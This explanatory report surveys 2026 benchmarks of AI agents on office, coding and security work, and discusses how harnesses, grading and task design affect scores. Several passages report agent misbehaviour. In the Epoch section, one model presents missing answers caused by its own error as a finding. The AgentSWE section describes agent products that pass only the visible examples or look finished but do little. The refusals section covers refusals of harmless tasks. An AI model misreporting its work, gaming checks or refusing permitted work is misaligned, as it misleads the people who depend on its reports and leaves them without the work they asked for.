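People rarely give their assistants such complete briefs. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace contains 188 files, such as emails, spreadsheets, receipts and chat logs. Some records are out of date or contradict each other, and some workspaces include phishing emails.

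A language model grades 90 of the tasks against lists of criteria, and code tests grade the other 10. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Just over half the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email reply.

The first results, in November 2026, covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models. By December the researchers had 84,600 attempts by 19 models. They tested each model at three levels of reasoning effort, and almost all of the models in five harnesses. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score (62.5%), just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). Sol cost about a sixth as much as GPT-6 Astra. The highest score at a single effort level was 66.4%, from GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting.

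In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it for that evening. Another has a table, but at a more distant branch. The agent must also name the files that support its conclusions about budget and timing.

Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts (26%) passed. Another 518 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Without that requirement, 87% would have passed. The missing file names would matter little to someone looking for a place to eat, but they would be a problem for an auditor who needed to trace a payment.

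Omissions were common in other tasks too. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures in the November results involved omitted information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. The half-finished lists on AutomationBench are a similar problem.

In December, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reported 15.7% for November. The December results include seven more models, so the increase doesn't show that agents became less safe. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed on safety.

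These percentages don't measure harm. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a safety criterion because the agent's plan didn't account for a school pickup, but Koc and colleagues stress that this is not a count of children left without care. The grader may also be too strict, so the true failure rate could be noticeably lower. When people checked a small sample of its decisions, they agreed with 81 of the 84 safety passes but only 10 of the 17 safety failures.

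Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every attempt had the same independent 62.5% chance of success, Astra would pass only 24% of tasks all three times (0.625³). It therefore does some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time. A company could use repeated trials to find out which tasks are which. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) notes that some of the variation may come from the grader, which judged each attempt only once.

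ShellBench also measures how much the harness matters. Among the 18 models tested in all five harnesses, the typical gap between the best and worst model was 47.9 points, compared with 8.3 points between the best and worst harness for the same model. Among the five best models, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6, so choosing a harness can matter as much as choosing among the leading models. Koc and colleagues don't treat this as a general rule, because selecting the five highest scorers necessarily narrows the gap between models.

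### A changing workday

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has several jobs in progress at once and keeps receiving new ones, as an employee usually does. The test consists of 56 simulated nine-hour days, each with nine workplace systems, a 29-document company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent answers routine requests while working on projects that involve several departments. It passes a day only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited.

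Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

All-or-nothing scoring over a whole day may explain why the models' scores differ so much, since two agents that both look competent on a single duty can pass very different shares of days. If each day had 16 independent duties, an agent with a 98% chance of completing each one correctly would pass about 72% of days, while one with a 90% chance would pass only about 19%.

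It is harder to explain why Fable 5.2 did better on whole days of work than on ShellBench's single tasks. The handbook may help by giving the agent an obvious place to look for the rules, whereas in ShellBench the deciding fact may be in any of 188 files. ORGWorld's colleagues may also be easier to deal with than real ones. They follow prewritten scripts, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test of agents in a simulated organisation. A score of 69.6% is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would cope with people who are vague or change their minds.

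### An employer's standard

In the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI tests models on its own regular tasks, many of which have no answer that a program can check. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, meeting 65% of the items on the grading rubrics.

Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised the work on all of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over 65% of its work to agents. The items that agents met may also be the easier ones.

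Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

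Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none met the employee standard. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's own index of general AI capability.

The average score somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work agents can do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks as agents master them, the average could stay flat while agents take over more of the work. Epoch is also a single research organisation, and a company with more routine work might be able to delegate more.

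### Passing checks and finishing a job

SWE-CoWork tests programming, but much of the difficulty is in finding out what colleagues want, as in most office jobs. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes 101 assignments in a simulated software company. In each one, the requirements are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the 11 models. They passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a software change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

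At the first stage, Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. Later, agents sometimes failed to build requirements they had learned about. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

The researchers then gave Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start. The models' test scores rose by about 16 points, but the share of assignments they completed did not improve.

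If each assignment had six independent checks, raising the pass rate from 63% to 79% should have increased completion from about 6% to 24%. Completion didn't increase, which suggests that most assignments contained at least one requirement the agents couldn't meet even when they had it in writing. The researchers blame the whole process of gathering requirements, reconciling them, building the software and checking it.

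Two other programming tests show similar gaps. Faisal also reports that agents averaged 78.1% on a benchmark from the payments company Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents to a user's requirements. They found that the finished products routinely did less than the builders' demonstrations suggested. Some worked only on the examples the builder could see, and others had code that looked complete but did little when it ran.

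### Results from earlier in 2026

The available scores for four other tests are older. The best AutomationBench score rose more than fivefold between April and November, so today's agents would probably do better on these tests.

*Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on the add-ons that users of AI agents were downloading most. Of the 105 tasks, 87 involve business services such as email, finance and customer records, and 18 involve repairing files or software on a computer. In spring 2026, the best of 13 models passed 66.7% of the tasks. Repairs were easier than business work, and agents had particular trouble with human resources, management and tasks that crossed several systems. Human resources is also the area where the best score on AutomationBench is lowest, so that weakness probably isn't peculiar to Zapier's tasks.

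Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) asks agents to diagnose 59 failures in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many computers. In one, customers can't reach a website, and the agent has to trace the problem to a network rule that blocks all traffic to it. An agent that misses any cause of a failure scores zero on it. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so naming the only true cause and a false one earns 50%. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 turns on average, compared with 31 for GPT-5.5, but scored only 30%.

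Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries for a test called Agents' Last Exam. The assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or building a financial model, would normally take a person several hours to several weeks. An agent gets no credit for an incomplete or partly wrong product. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness was the best system in July, completing 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest assignments it completed 8.6%, and the average for all systems was 2.6%.

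SaaS-Bench had the lowest scores of the four. Agents complete its 106 tasks by operating 23 working business applications through the screen. The strongest model in the original results completed fewer than 4% of the tasks. A leading agent would still have to keep track of a job that averages over 100 steps, though Artificial Analysis' browser results suggest that clicking and typing would no longer be its main obstacle.

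### What separates high scores from low ones

Much of the variation in Astra's scores comes from differences in the conditions of the work. The table includes ORGWorld for comparison, although EconoTimes doesn't give Astra's result on it.

| Test | What the request leaves open | What the agent must find | Rules | Does partial work count? | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser test | Very little | Little beyond the supplied files | The brief | Yes | 98% |
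| Epoch Automation Reports | Questions of judgement and style | Background and patterns in past work | The employer's standards | Yes, but only 100% is acceptable | 65% |
| ShellBench | Which records to trust | Evidence among about 188 files | Safety criteria | No | 62.5% |
| AutomationBench | Which records and policy apply | Commands, records and policies across applications | Company policies | No | 41.4% |
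| SWE-CoWork | Many of the requirements | Requirements held by 26 colleagues | Requirements that sometimes conflict | No | Under 8% |
| ORGWorld | Work that arrives during the day | Procedures and colleagues' contributions | A 29-document handbook | No | — |

AutomationBench is fairly typical of tests that combine messy information with all-or-nothing scoring. The best agent completes 56% of AutomationBench tasks, compared with 66% on ShellBench and 70% on ORGWorld. These figures are not a reliable guide to performance on clean editing tasks, nor is the browser test's 98% a reliable guide to performance on work that requires interpreting company policy.

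The tests differ in many ways at once, so comparing their total scores can't show how much each condition matters. Results within a single test are better evidence.

Agents seem to do a good deal better when the task is clearly specified. On Epoch's tasks, the same models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

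The evidence on finding context is mixed. Hints about which commands to call helped a lot on AutomationBench, but a full list of requirements did not change completion on SWE-CoWork. The two kinds of help differ, because a list of requirements specifies what to build but not how. Better search would help an agent that fails because it lacks a fact, but not one that has all the facts and still can't plan or finish the job.

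Real workplaces may require more searching than these tests do. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that two earlier simulated companies contained only the systems and data their tasks needed. The simulations lacked the history of operations that a real company accumulates, and they didn't give employees different views of the company.

On ShellBench, agents met every correctness criterion in 48% of attempts, and 43% of attempts passed once the safety criteria counted as well. The safety rules therefore lowered the pass rate by about five points, much less than the correctness criteria did. This calculation wouldn't work for AutomationBench, where a company policy often determines the correct action.

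Whether partial work counts can affect scores more than any of these. On SWE-CoWork, the same runs scored 63% with partial credit and under 8% without it. On Stripe's benchmark, they scored 78% with it and 29% without.

### Where the tests disagree

Which model is best depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 matched GPT-6 Astra on the browser test and on SWE-CoWork but trailed it by more than 15 points on ShellBench. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon by 14 points on ORGWorld but by only 3 on ShellBench, while Google's models lead most areas of AutomationBench. A company therefore can't safely choose an agent for one kind of work based on rankings from a test of another kind.

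These tests also give conflicting evidence on whether more reasoning helps. On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19 points. The exception was Gemini 4 Carbon, which lost 4 points. On AutomationBench, the best effort setting for Gemini 4 Neon varied with the business area.

The newest model is not always the best choice either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% on ShellBench, while the older GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.5%. At the highest effort setting, the newer model scored higher, with 66.4% against 64.3%. It scored 50.5% at a low effort setting, so a buyer who upgraded but kept that setting could end up with a worse agent than before.

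## Whether low scores reflect the agents or the tests

An agent can score badly on a benchmark because it is bad at the work or because the benchmark measures the work badly. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, explains that a model that does well on a valid intelligence test is in some sense intelligent. If the test is not valid, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that passing the bar exam reveals little about whether a model could do a lawyer's job, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions.

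A test can give consistent results and still be invalid. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) graded 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations both by comparing the final database with the correct one and by having a language model read the transcript. The language model gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2%. Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that violated company policy, such as cancelling a reservation. The language model passed at least 10 of them, apparently because the conversations ended smoothly.

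Programs can be consistently wrong too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". It will always accept the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

People who infer from low scores that vendors are misleading their customers rely on an argument like this:

1. The tasks resemble real work.
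2. The grader is right.
3. The harness lets the model do its best.
4. A low score therefore shows that agents cannot do such work.
5. Vendors' claims are therefore false.

The argument starts with three assumptions about the test. Each is partly wrong, and the errors make some scores too low and others too high.

### Realistic tasks and hardened tasks

AutomationBench's tasks broadly resemble real requests, because Shepard and Salimans based them on workflows that Zapier's customers had tried to automate. But they also made the tasks harder until current models failed. They added irrelevant records, gave wrong entries names similar to those of the right ones, hid important facts in places an agent had to search, and wrote rules that override the obvious choice. They found these techniques by testing what current models struggled with.

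Hardening lowers the first scores by design and can exaggerate later progress. Suppose a test maker writes 1,000 tasks, finds that the best model passes 600, and publishes only the 400 that it fails. If a later model passes those 600 and half of the rest, the score on the published test rises from 0% to 50%, while the score on all 1,000 tasks rises from 60% to 80%.

| | All 1,000 tasks | The 400 published tasks |
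|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 0% |
| New model | 80% | 50% |

If a benchmark's developers discard the easy tasks, an older model looks incapable on the published test, and a 20-point improvement can look like a 50-point one. Zapier's team made easy tasks harder instead of discarding them, but the effect is similar. The rise in AutomationBench scores since April is real progress on these tasks, but it probably overstates progress on office work in general. Hong and colleagues point out that developers often calibrate benchmarks to the abilities of earlier AI systems, not to human performance.

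Scores on a test can start low and rise quickly even if its maker did not pick tasks to defeat the models. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, and people judge whether each result is as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Newer models with stronger harnesses have since completed substantially more, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

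Making tasks harder also works only where models have a weakness to expose. When Artificial Analysis built its browser test of office work, it tried making tasks harder until a model failed, by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had caused earlier failures. This produced no fair tasks that could separate the best models on browser use. Zapier wrote tasks that every model failed in April. If those tasks were fair, this suggests that hidden rules and misleading records were a real weakness.

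The low scores may partly reflect the tests. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that some tasks may be unrealistic or impossible, because language models helped write them and people checked only samples. The tasks also contain an unusual number of traps. Shepard and Salimans count five difficulties in the fire-drill task and six in the one about clashing meetings. Outdated exchange rates, near-identical customer names and superseded emails occur in real offices, but most requests probably don't involve five or six such problems at once.

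The ban on clarifying questions is another way the test differs from office work. Zapier says the agent must find what it needs "the way a new hire would: by looking", but a new hire unsure whether Meridian Corp was an Enterprise customer could also ask a colleague. Lifting the ban might not help current agents much, since agents on APIFlow-Bench rarely asked questions even when they could.

The most important omission is a human baseline, the score that competent people get on the same tasks under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis notes that experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a score there that may look mediocre can match expert performance. Shepard and Salimans report no such figure for AutomationBench. A careful office worker would probably score well below 100% if they had never seen the company, could not ask anyone and failed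 the whole task for one wrong detail. Nobody can tell from the published results whether that worker would beat Gemini 4 Neon's 56%.

The hint experiment suggests that most AutomationBench tasks are solvable. The benchmark is a reasonable test of difficult workflows with hidden rules. Its name suggests something broader, but its scores do not apply to simple workflows, which even small models handle well.

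### Faulty graders and impossible tasks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* divides the faults of agent benchmarks into invalid tasks and invalid grading. A task is invalid if an agent can pass it without the ability being tested, or cannot pass it despite having that ability. Grading is invalid if it passes wrong work or rejects correct work. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found invalid tasks in seven and invalid grading in seven.

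Several of these faults inflated agents' scores. Some of τ-bench's airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. On KernelBench, a programming test, weak checks raised scores by 31 percentage points. AutomationBench avoids the empty-response problem because every task requires at least one change to the data.

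Audits in 2026 mostly turned up errors that made scores too low. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, although its makers had reviewed the tasks extensively before release. In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions did not match the checks. One grader required the agent to leave a database file identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the test had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the computer's resources, such as memory or time, were too limited. (Some tasks had several defects.)

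Buchanan and colleagues repaired the tasks and retested 19 agents. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Five tasks with faulty checks accounted for most of the change. Before the repairs, agents passed each of these tasks at most 15% of the time. Afterwards, they passed them more than half the time.

OpenAI found larger problems in two programming benchmarks built from the histories of real software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these tasks flawed, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One task's tests required a function name that the task description never gave. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

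OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones too. Some have weak tests that accept incomplete work, and in others a model may have guessed what the hidden tests required. A benchmark can therefore both reject good work and accept bad work, and its total score doesn't show how far these errors cancel out.

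*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant audit for office work. The team rechecked 150 recorded failures from five tests in which agents operate a computer through its screen. The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of cases, because the grader had rejected acceptable work (10.7%) or the task was impossible (4.7%). One task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery data. The audit covered only failures, so it could not detect wrong work that graders had passed.

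The error rate varied widely with the type of check. On WebArena, which often compares an agent's written answer with a reference, 5 of 23 failures were wrong verdicts. On WorkArena, where a program inspects business records much as AutomationBench's grader does, the researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a true error rate as high as about 12% could have produced it.

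A well-designed grader can still have bugs. Wan and colleagues had an outside reviewer attack APIFlow-Bench's grader by looking for correct solutions it would reject and wrong answers it would accept. Six attacks succeeded, all because of bugs in the code rather than flaws in the design.

Outsiders cannot inspect AutomationBench's private tasks, so their error rate is unknown. The hint experiment would reveal many impossible tasks but might miss unfair ones, because the hints include clues about the values to enter and could supply a requirement that the original request should have stated. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a task as a possible mistake in the test if agents fail it in every one of many trials. Zapier could apply this by publishing the number of private tasks that no model has passed.

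If 30% of the private tasks were impossible, about the worst rate these audits found across a whole benchmark, excluding them would raise April's best score from 9.9% to about 14% and November's from 56% to about 80%. Impossible tasks therefore cannot explain the low scores in spring, but they could explain a good part of November's remaining failures.

### Harnesses, time limits and refusals

A capable model can also fail because of its harness, the software around it. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model's score on a small set of programming tasks varied by nearly 48 points between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so the low score was mostly a result of poor setup.

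The differences are usually much smaller when the harnesses are well made and properly connected. On their largest set of tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a test of agents on AI research work, compared three models under three harness settings and found the same ranking each time. The best score from three attempts hardly changed with the harness, but the average changed more, so the harness mainly affected how consistent the agents were.

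The best harness depends on the model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven harnesses on 274 workflow tasks. Choosing a harness for each model produced a higher number of fully correct results than choosing one for all of them, in all 20 checks on tasks not used to make the choice. Zapier runs every model in the same harness, which makes the comparison consistent but probably lowers some models' scores by a few points.

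*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) is closer to AutomationBench because it tests whether agents follow a bank's conduct rules. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, handled 93.6% of 156 cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but 82.1% when it could reach the policy only by searching. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the opposite pattern and tied for first place in the search harness. Across all four models, average scores were lowest in the search harness (87.3%) and highest in the reviewer harness (92.1%). AutomationBench also makes agents search for policies, so a company that gave its agent the rules directly might avoid some of the failures.

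Time limits can have a similar effect. At Terminal-Bench's standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts in Buchanan and colleagues' tests ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness than in a plain one. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, because the plain harness had slowed the model without making it less able. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. This difference matters much less to a company that runs an agent overnight than to one that uses an agent to answer waiting customers. AutomationBench limits steps, and agents rarely reach the limit, so extra time would probably not raise its scores much.

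Refusals lower scores for a different reason. When a safety filter blocks a harmless task and the grader records a failure, the score reflects the filter's caution rather than the model's skill. If Zapier had counted every AutomationBench task with a refusal as a failure, Claude Fable 5.1 could not have scored above 60%. In one security study, a model refused every task, so its result doesn't measure its ability. But counting refusals as failures makes sense for a buyer who can only use the model with its filter on and has no second model to take over, because the refused tasks remain unfinished.

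### Why scores can also be too high

A model may have already seen a test's answers. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public sources. In its February audit, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recall details of SWE-bench Verified. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini recited parts of the task description and the official solution, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

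Private tasks reduce this risk but do not remove it. Dong and colleagues warn that developers may reuse the logs of a test as training data. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the test maker has to trust the developer not to keep them.

Developers can also train a model on similar tasks without seeing the private ones. Zapier's private and public tasks started from a similar mix, and Zapier offers the share of checks passed as a reward signal for training. Some of what a model learns this way would be useful at work, such as checking the date on a record before relying on it. Other lessons might not carry over, such as trusting the newest row, which is always correct in the Meridian task but may be a typing error in a real spreadsheet.

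Selective reporting inflates published scores further. A developer can run several harnesses and effort settings and advertise the best result, as with the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives two programming scores for versions of GPT-5, 80.0% from the vendor and 72.8% from an open-source harness, although differences in model version and settings may explain some of the gap.

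Finally, simulated applications present fewer obstacles than real ones. In AutomationBench, no colleague edits a record while the agent is working on it. Shepard and Salimans state that the simulations do not behave exactly like the real products. An agent that passes a task in the simulation could still fail it in the real application because of an expired password, an outage or a customer record that changed midway through.

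### Who makes the tests

Many test makers sell something related to the test. Clifton says Zapier processes over 2 billion automated tasks a month, and the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* lists free and paid versions of its agent product. Zapier benefits if buyers believe models need help to automate their work, because it sells that help. In April, Zapier's simplified tool descriptions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by a third. But Zapier's agents also run on these models, so it has no interest in making them look useless.

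Other companies have different interests. The Center for AI Safety developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, which sells training data. A difficult test can increase demand for such data. OpenAI competes on the programming benchmarks it audited and could gain by blaming the tests for its models' failures. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, however, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and marked more tasks as broken than OpenAI's automated review did.

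Some features of AutomationBench limit Zapier's influence on the results. A program grades the work, so Zapier cannot favour a model by grading generously. Anyone can inspect the 600 public tasks and their checks, and the leaderboard ranks other companies' models, not Zapier's own agent. Artificial Analysis also runs the private tasks itself. It can confirm the scores, but its results are not independent evidence that the tasks are fair, because it works in partnership with Zapier and uses Zapier's tasks and checks. Zapier still chooses the workflows and traps, and those choices probably affect the scores more than anything in the grading.

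### What a low score can establish

The April results show that the models available then, working alone from a single instruction in a plain harness, rarely completed difficult cross-application workflows without a mistake. They do not show that agents cannot do the work. The objections above do not change the finding about those models. Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have completed only about 20% of the others when given just the tools it needed.

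The same conclusion no longer holds for the best models, which now complete more than half of the tasks. Their ability is also harder to judge, because the possible errors matter more at this level. Gemini 4 Neon's 56% could mean a success rate as high as 80% on sound tasks, or one below 56% in a real company with logins, outages and colleagues.

A low score counts against a vendor's claim only if the claim is about the same kind of work, done to the same standard and at about the same time. A vendor that promised in April to run complex workflows across a company's applications without supervision was claiming something that no tested model could do reliably, and a better harness is unlikely to have closed so large a gap. But AutomationBench does not test a vendor's claim that its agent can process refunds by following a written procedure.

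A vendor may object that the official scores are unfair to its product, which might have a better harness or a narrower job. It can then run the product on AutomationBench's public tasks, publish the result, and list any tasks it left out.

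## How well agents find attacks in security data

Security vendors also advertise agents that work alone, but test results vary even more for defensive security work than for office work. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on a test of finding attacks in computer logs, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on a test of investigating attacks in such logs. The July agent answered specific questions about a known attack, while the April agent had to discover for itself what had happened.

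### Threat hunting and other defensive work

A company's computers keep logs of events such as logins, program launches and network connections. Threat hunting means searching those logs for an attack that no security product has reported. The hunter doesn't know how many traces the attack left, so the search has no obvious stopping point. In other defensive tasks, the agent starts with more information.

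| Task | What the agent starts with | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Answering security questions | A question about general knowledge | An explanation or a choice of answer |
| Sorting alerts | A warning from a security product | A decision on whether the threat is real and how serious it is |
| Guided investigation | Logs and a specific question about a known attack | A fact, such as the address of the attacker's computer |
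| Threat hunting | Logs | The events that belong to the attack |

Language models are good at explaining known attacks. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* notes that a model can give a polished explanation of how attackers steal passwords, but that this only takes remembering facts, while hunting for attacks means investigating under uncertainty. Models also do well when someone has already described the attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) mentions a system that turns written threat reports into detection rules with 92% precision (the share of its output that was right) and 98% recall (the share of the right answers that it found).

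Simbian, which sells AI agents for security work, has a leaderboard for investigating alerts, based on 100 attack scenarios. *ExCyTIn-Bench* tests guided investigation with 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs. A good score on either is weak evidence of hunting ability, because the agent already knows from the alert or the question that something is wrong.

### How the Cyber Defense Benchmark works

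Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, tested hunting itself. Kumar is Simbian's chief executive. Each run of the test works as follows:

1. The researchers start from recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows computers. A procedure is one particular way of carrying out a step in an attack. Each has a label from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into "tactics", or aims, such as stealing passwords or collecting data.
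2. A simulator combines procedures into a campaign. It shifts the times and changes the names in the recordings, so that a model can't succeed by remembering them from its training data.
3. The agent receives a short briefing and a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records.
4. The agent writes a query in SQL, a language for searching databases, reads the result and writes another query. It can make up to 50.
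5. The agent submits the exact timestamps of the events it considers malicious.
6. A program compares those timestamps with an answer key. The researchers derived the key from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious patterns in logs in a standard format.

Suppose the attacker has stolen passwords from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. The agent could search for every program that opened LSASS. Some security software also opens LSASS, so the agent would have to check what each program was and what it did before and afterwards.

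To pass, a model needs at least 50% recall on every tactic. Chona and colleagues call this "the minimum bar for unsupervised SOC deployment", but that is a judgement, and a company might reasonably choose a different threshold. Finding half the events could be enough if they reveal the attack in time, but far too little if the missed events include the attacker setting up a way back in.

### The April 2026 results

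Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns, which covered 105 of the 106 procedures. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average and reached 50% recall on 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not reach 50% recall on any tactic. No run found every malicious event.

Simbian also released results for 11 models, based on more than 880 runs. Again none passed, and Opus 4.6 came first, ahead of the newer Opus 4.7. Black Hat MEA gives these figures:

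| Model | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.44% | $0.19 |

Opus found about three times as many events as Gemini 3 Flash at about 95 times the cost. Some agents stopped before using all their queries. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2%, often because the agent judged the task complete. Agents also gave up early on AutomationBench, but an agent hunting for attacks has even fewer signs that it has missed something. A larger query budget would help such an agent only if its harness also made it continue.

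Opus's score of 3.8% is based on individual records, so it does not mean that Opus missed 96% of attacks. One step of an attack can leave many records, and an analyst who finds a few of them can often trace the rest or disconnect the affected computer. The score also measures only recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless events Opus flagged by mistake.

The test also withholds tools that a security operations centre (SOC) would normally have. Its answer key comes from Sigma rules, so a conventional program running the same rules would presumably match most of the malicious events, though it might flag harmless ones too. The result is therefore good evidence that the April models could not hunt for attacks alone with only a database, but weaker evidence about a SOC where an agent works alongside ordinary detection software.

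### Why the same model scored both 46% and 4%

Simbian announced a much better-sounding result for Opus 4.6, which it said "detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per MITRE tactic". Many news reports repeated it. The model and the tasks don't explain the difference, because Black Hat MEA lists both figures for Opus 4.6 in the same set of results: a "coverage score" of 0.46 and 4.49% of malicious events found. (The paper's 3.8% is also a share of events. It comes from the five-model results, so the small difference from 4.49% probably reflects a different set of runs.)

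Averaging by tactic can produce a large gap of this kind. For example, an attack might leave 950 events under one tactic and 50 under another, and an agent might find few of the 950 but most of the 50.

| | Malicious events | Events flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tactic | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Second tactic | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| All events together | 1,000 | 64 | 6.4% |
| Average of the two tactics | | | 46% |

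The average gives both tactics equal weight, although one has 19 times as many events.

However, averaging is probably not the whole explanation. Jacobs reports that Opus's scores ranged from 63% on its strongest tactic, Resource Development (preparing the tools for an attack), to 25% on Collection (gathering data to steal). If Collection was its weakest tactic and each event belongs to only one tactic, Opus would have flagged at least 25% of all events, because an overall share can't be lower than the lowest of its parts, but it flagged under 5%.

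The coverage score therefore probably counts something larger than a single event. For example, it may count a procedure as detected once the agent flags any one of its events. An agent that flagged 4 of a procedure's 100 events would then get full credit for coverage and 4% for events.

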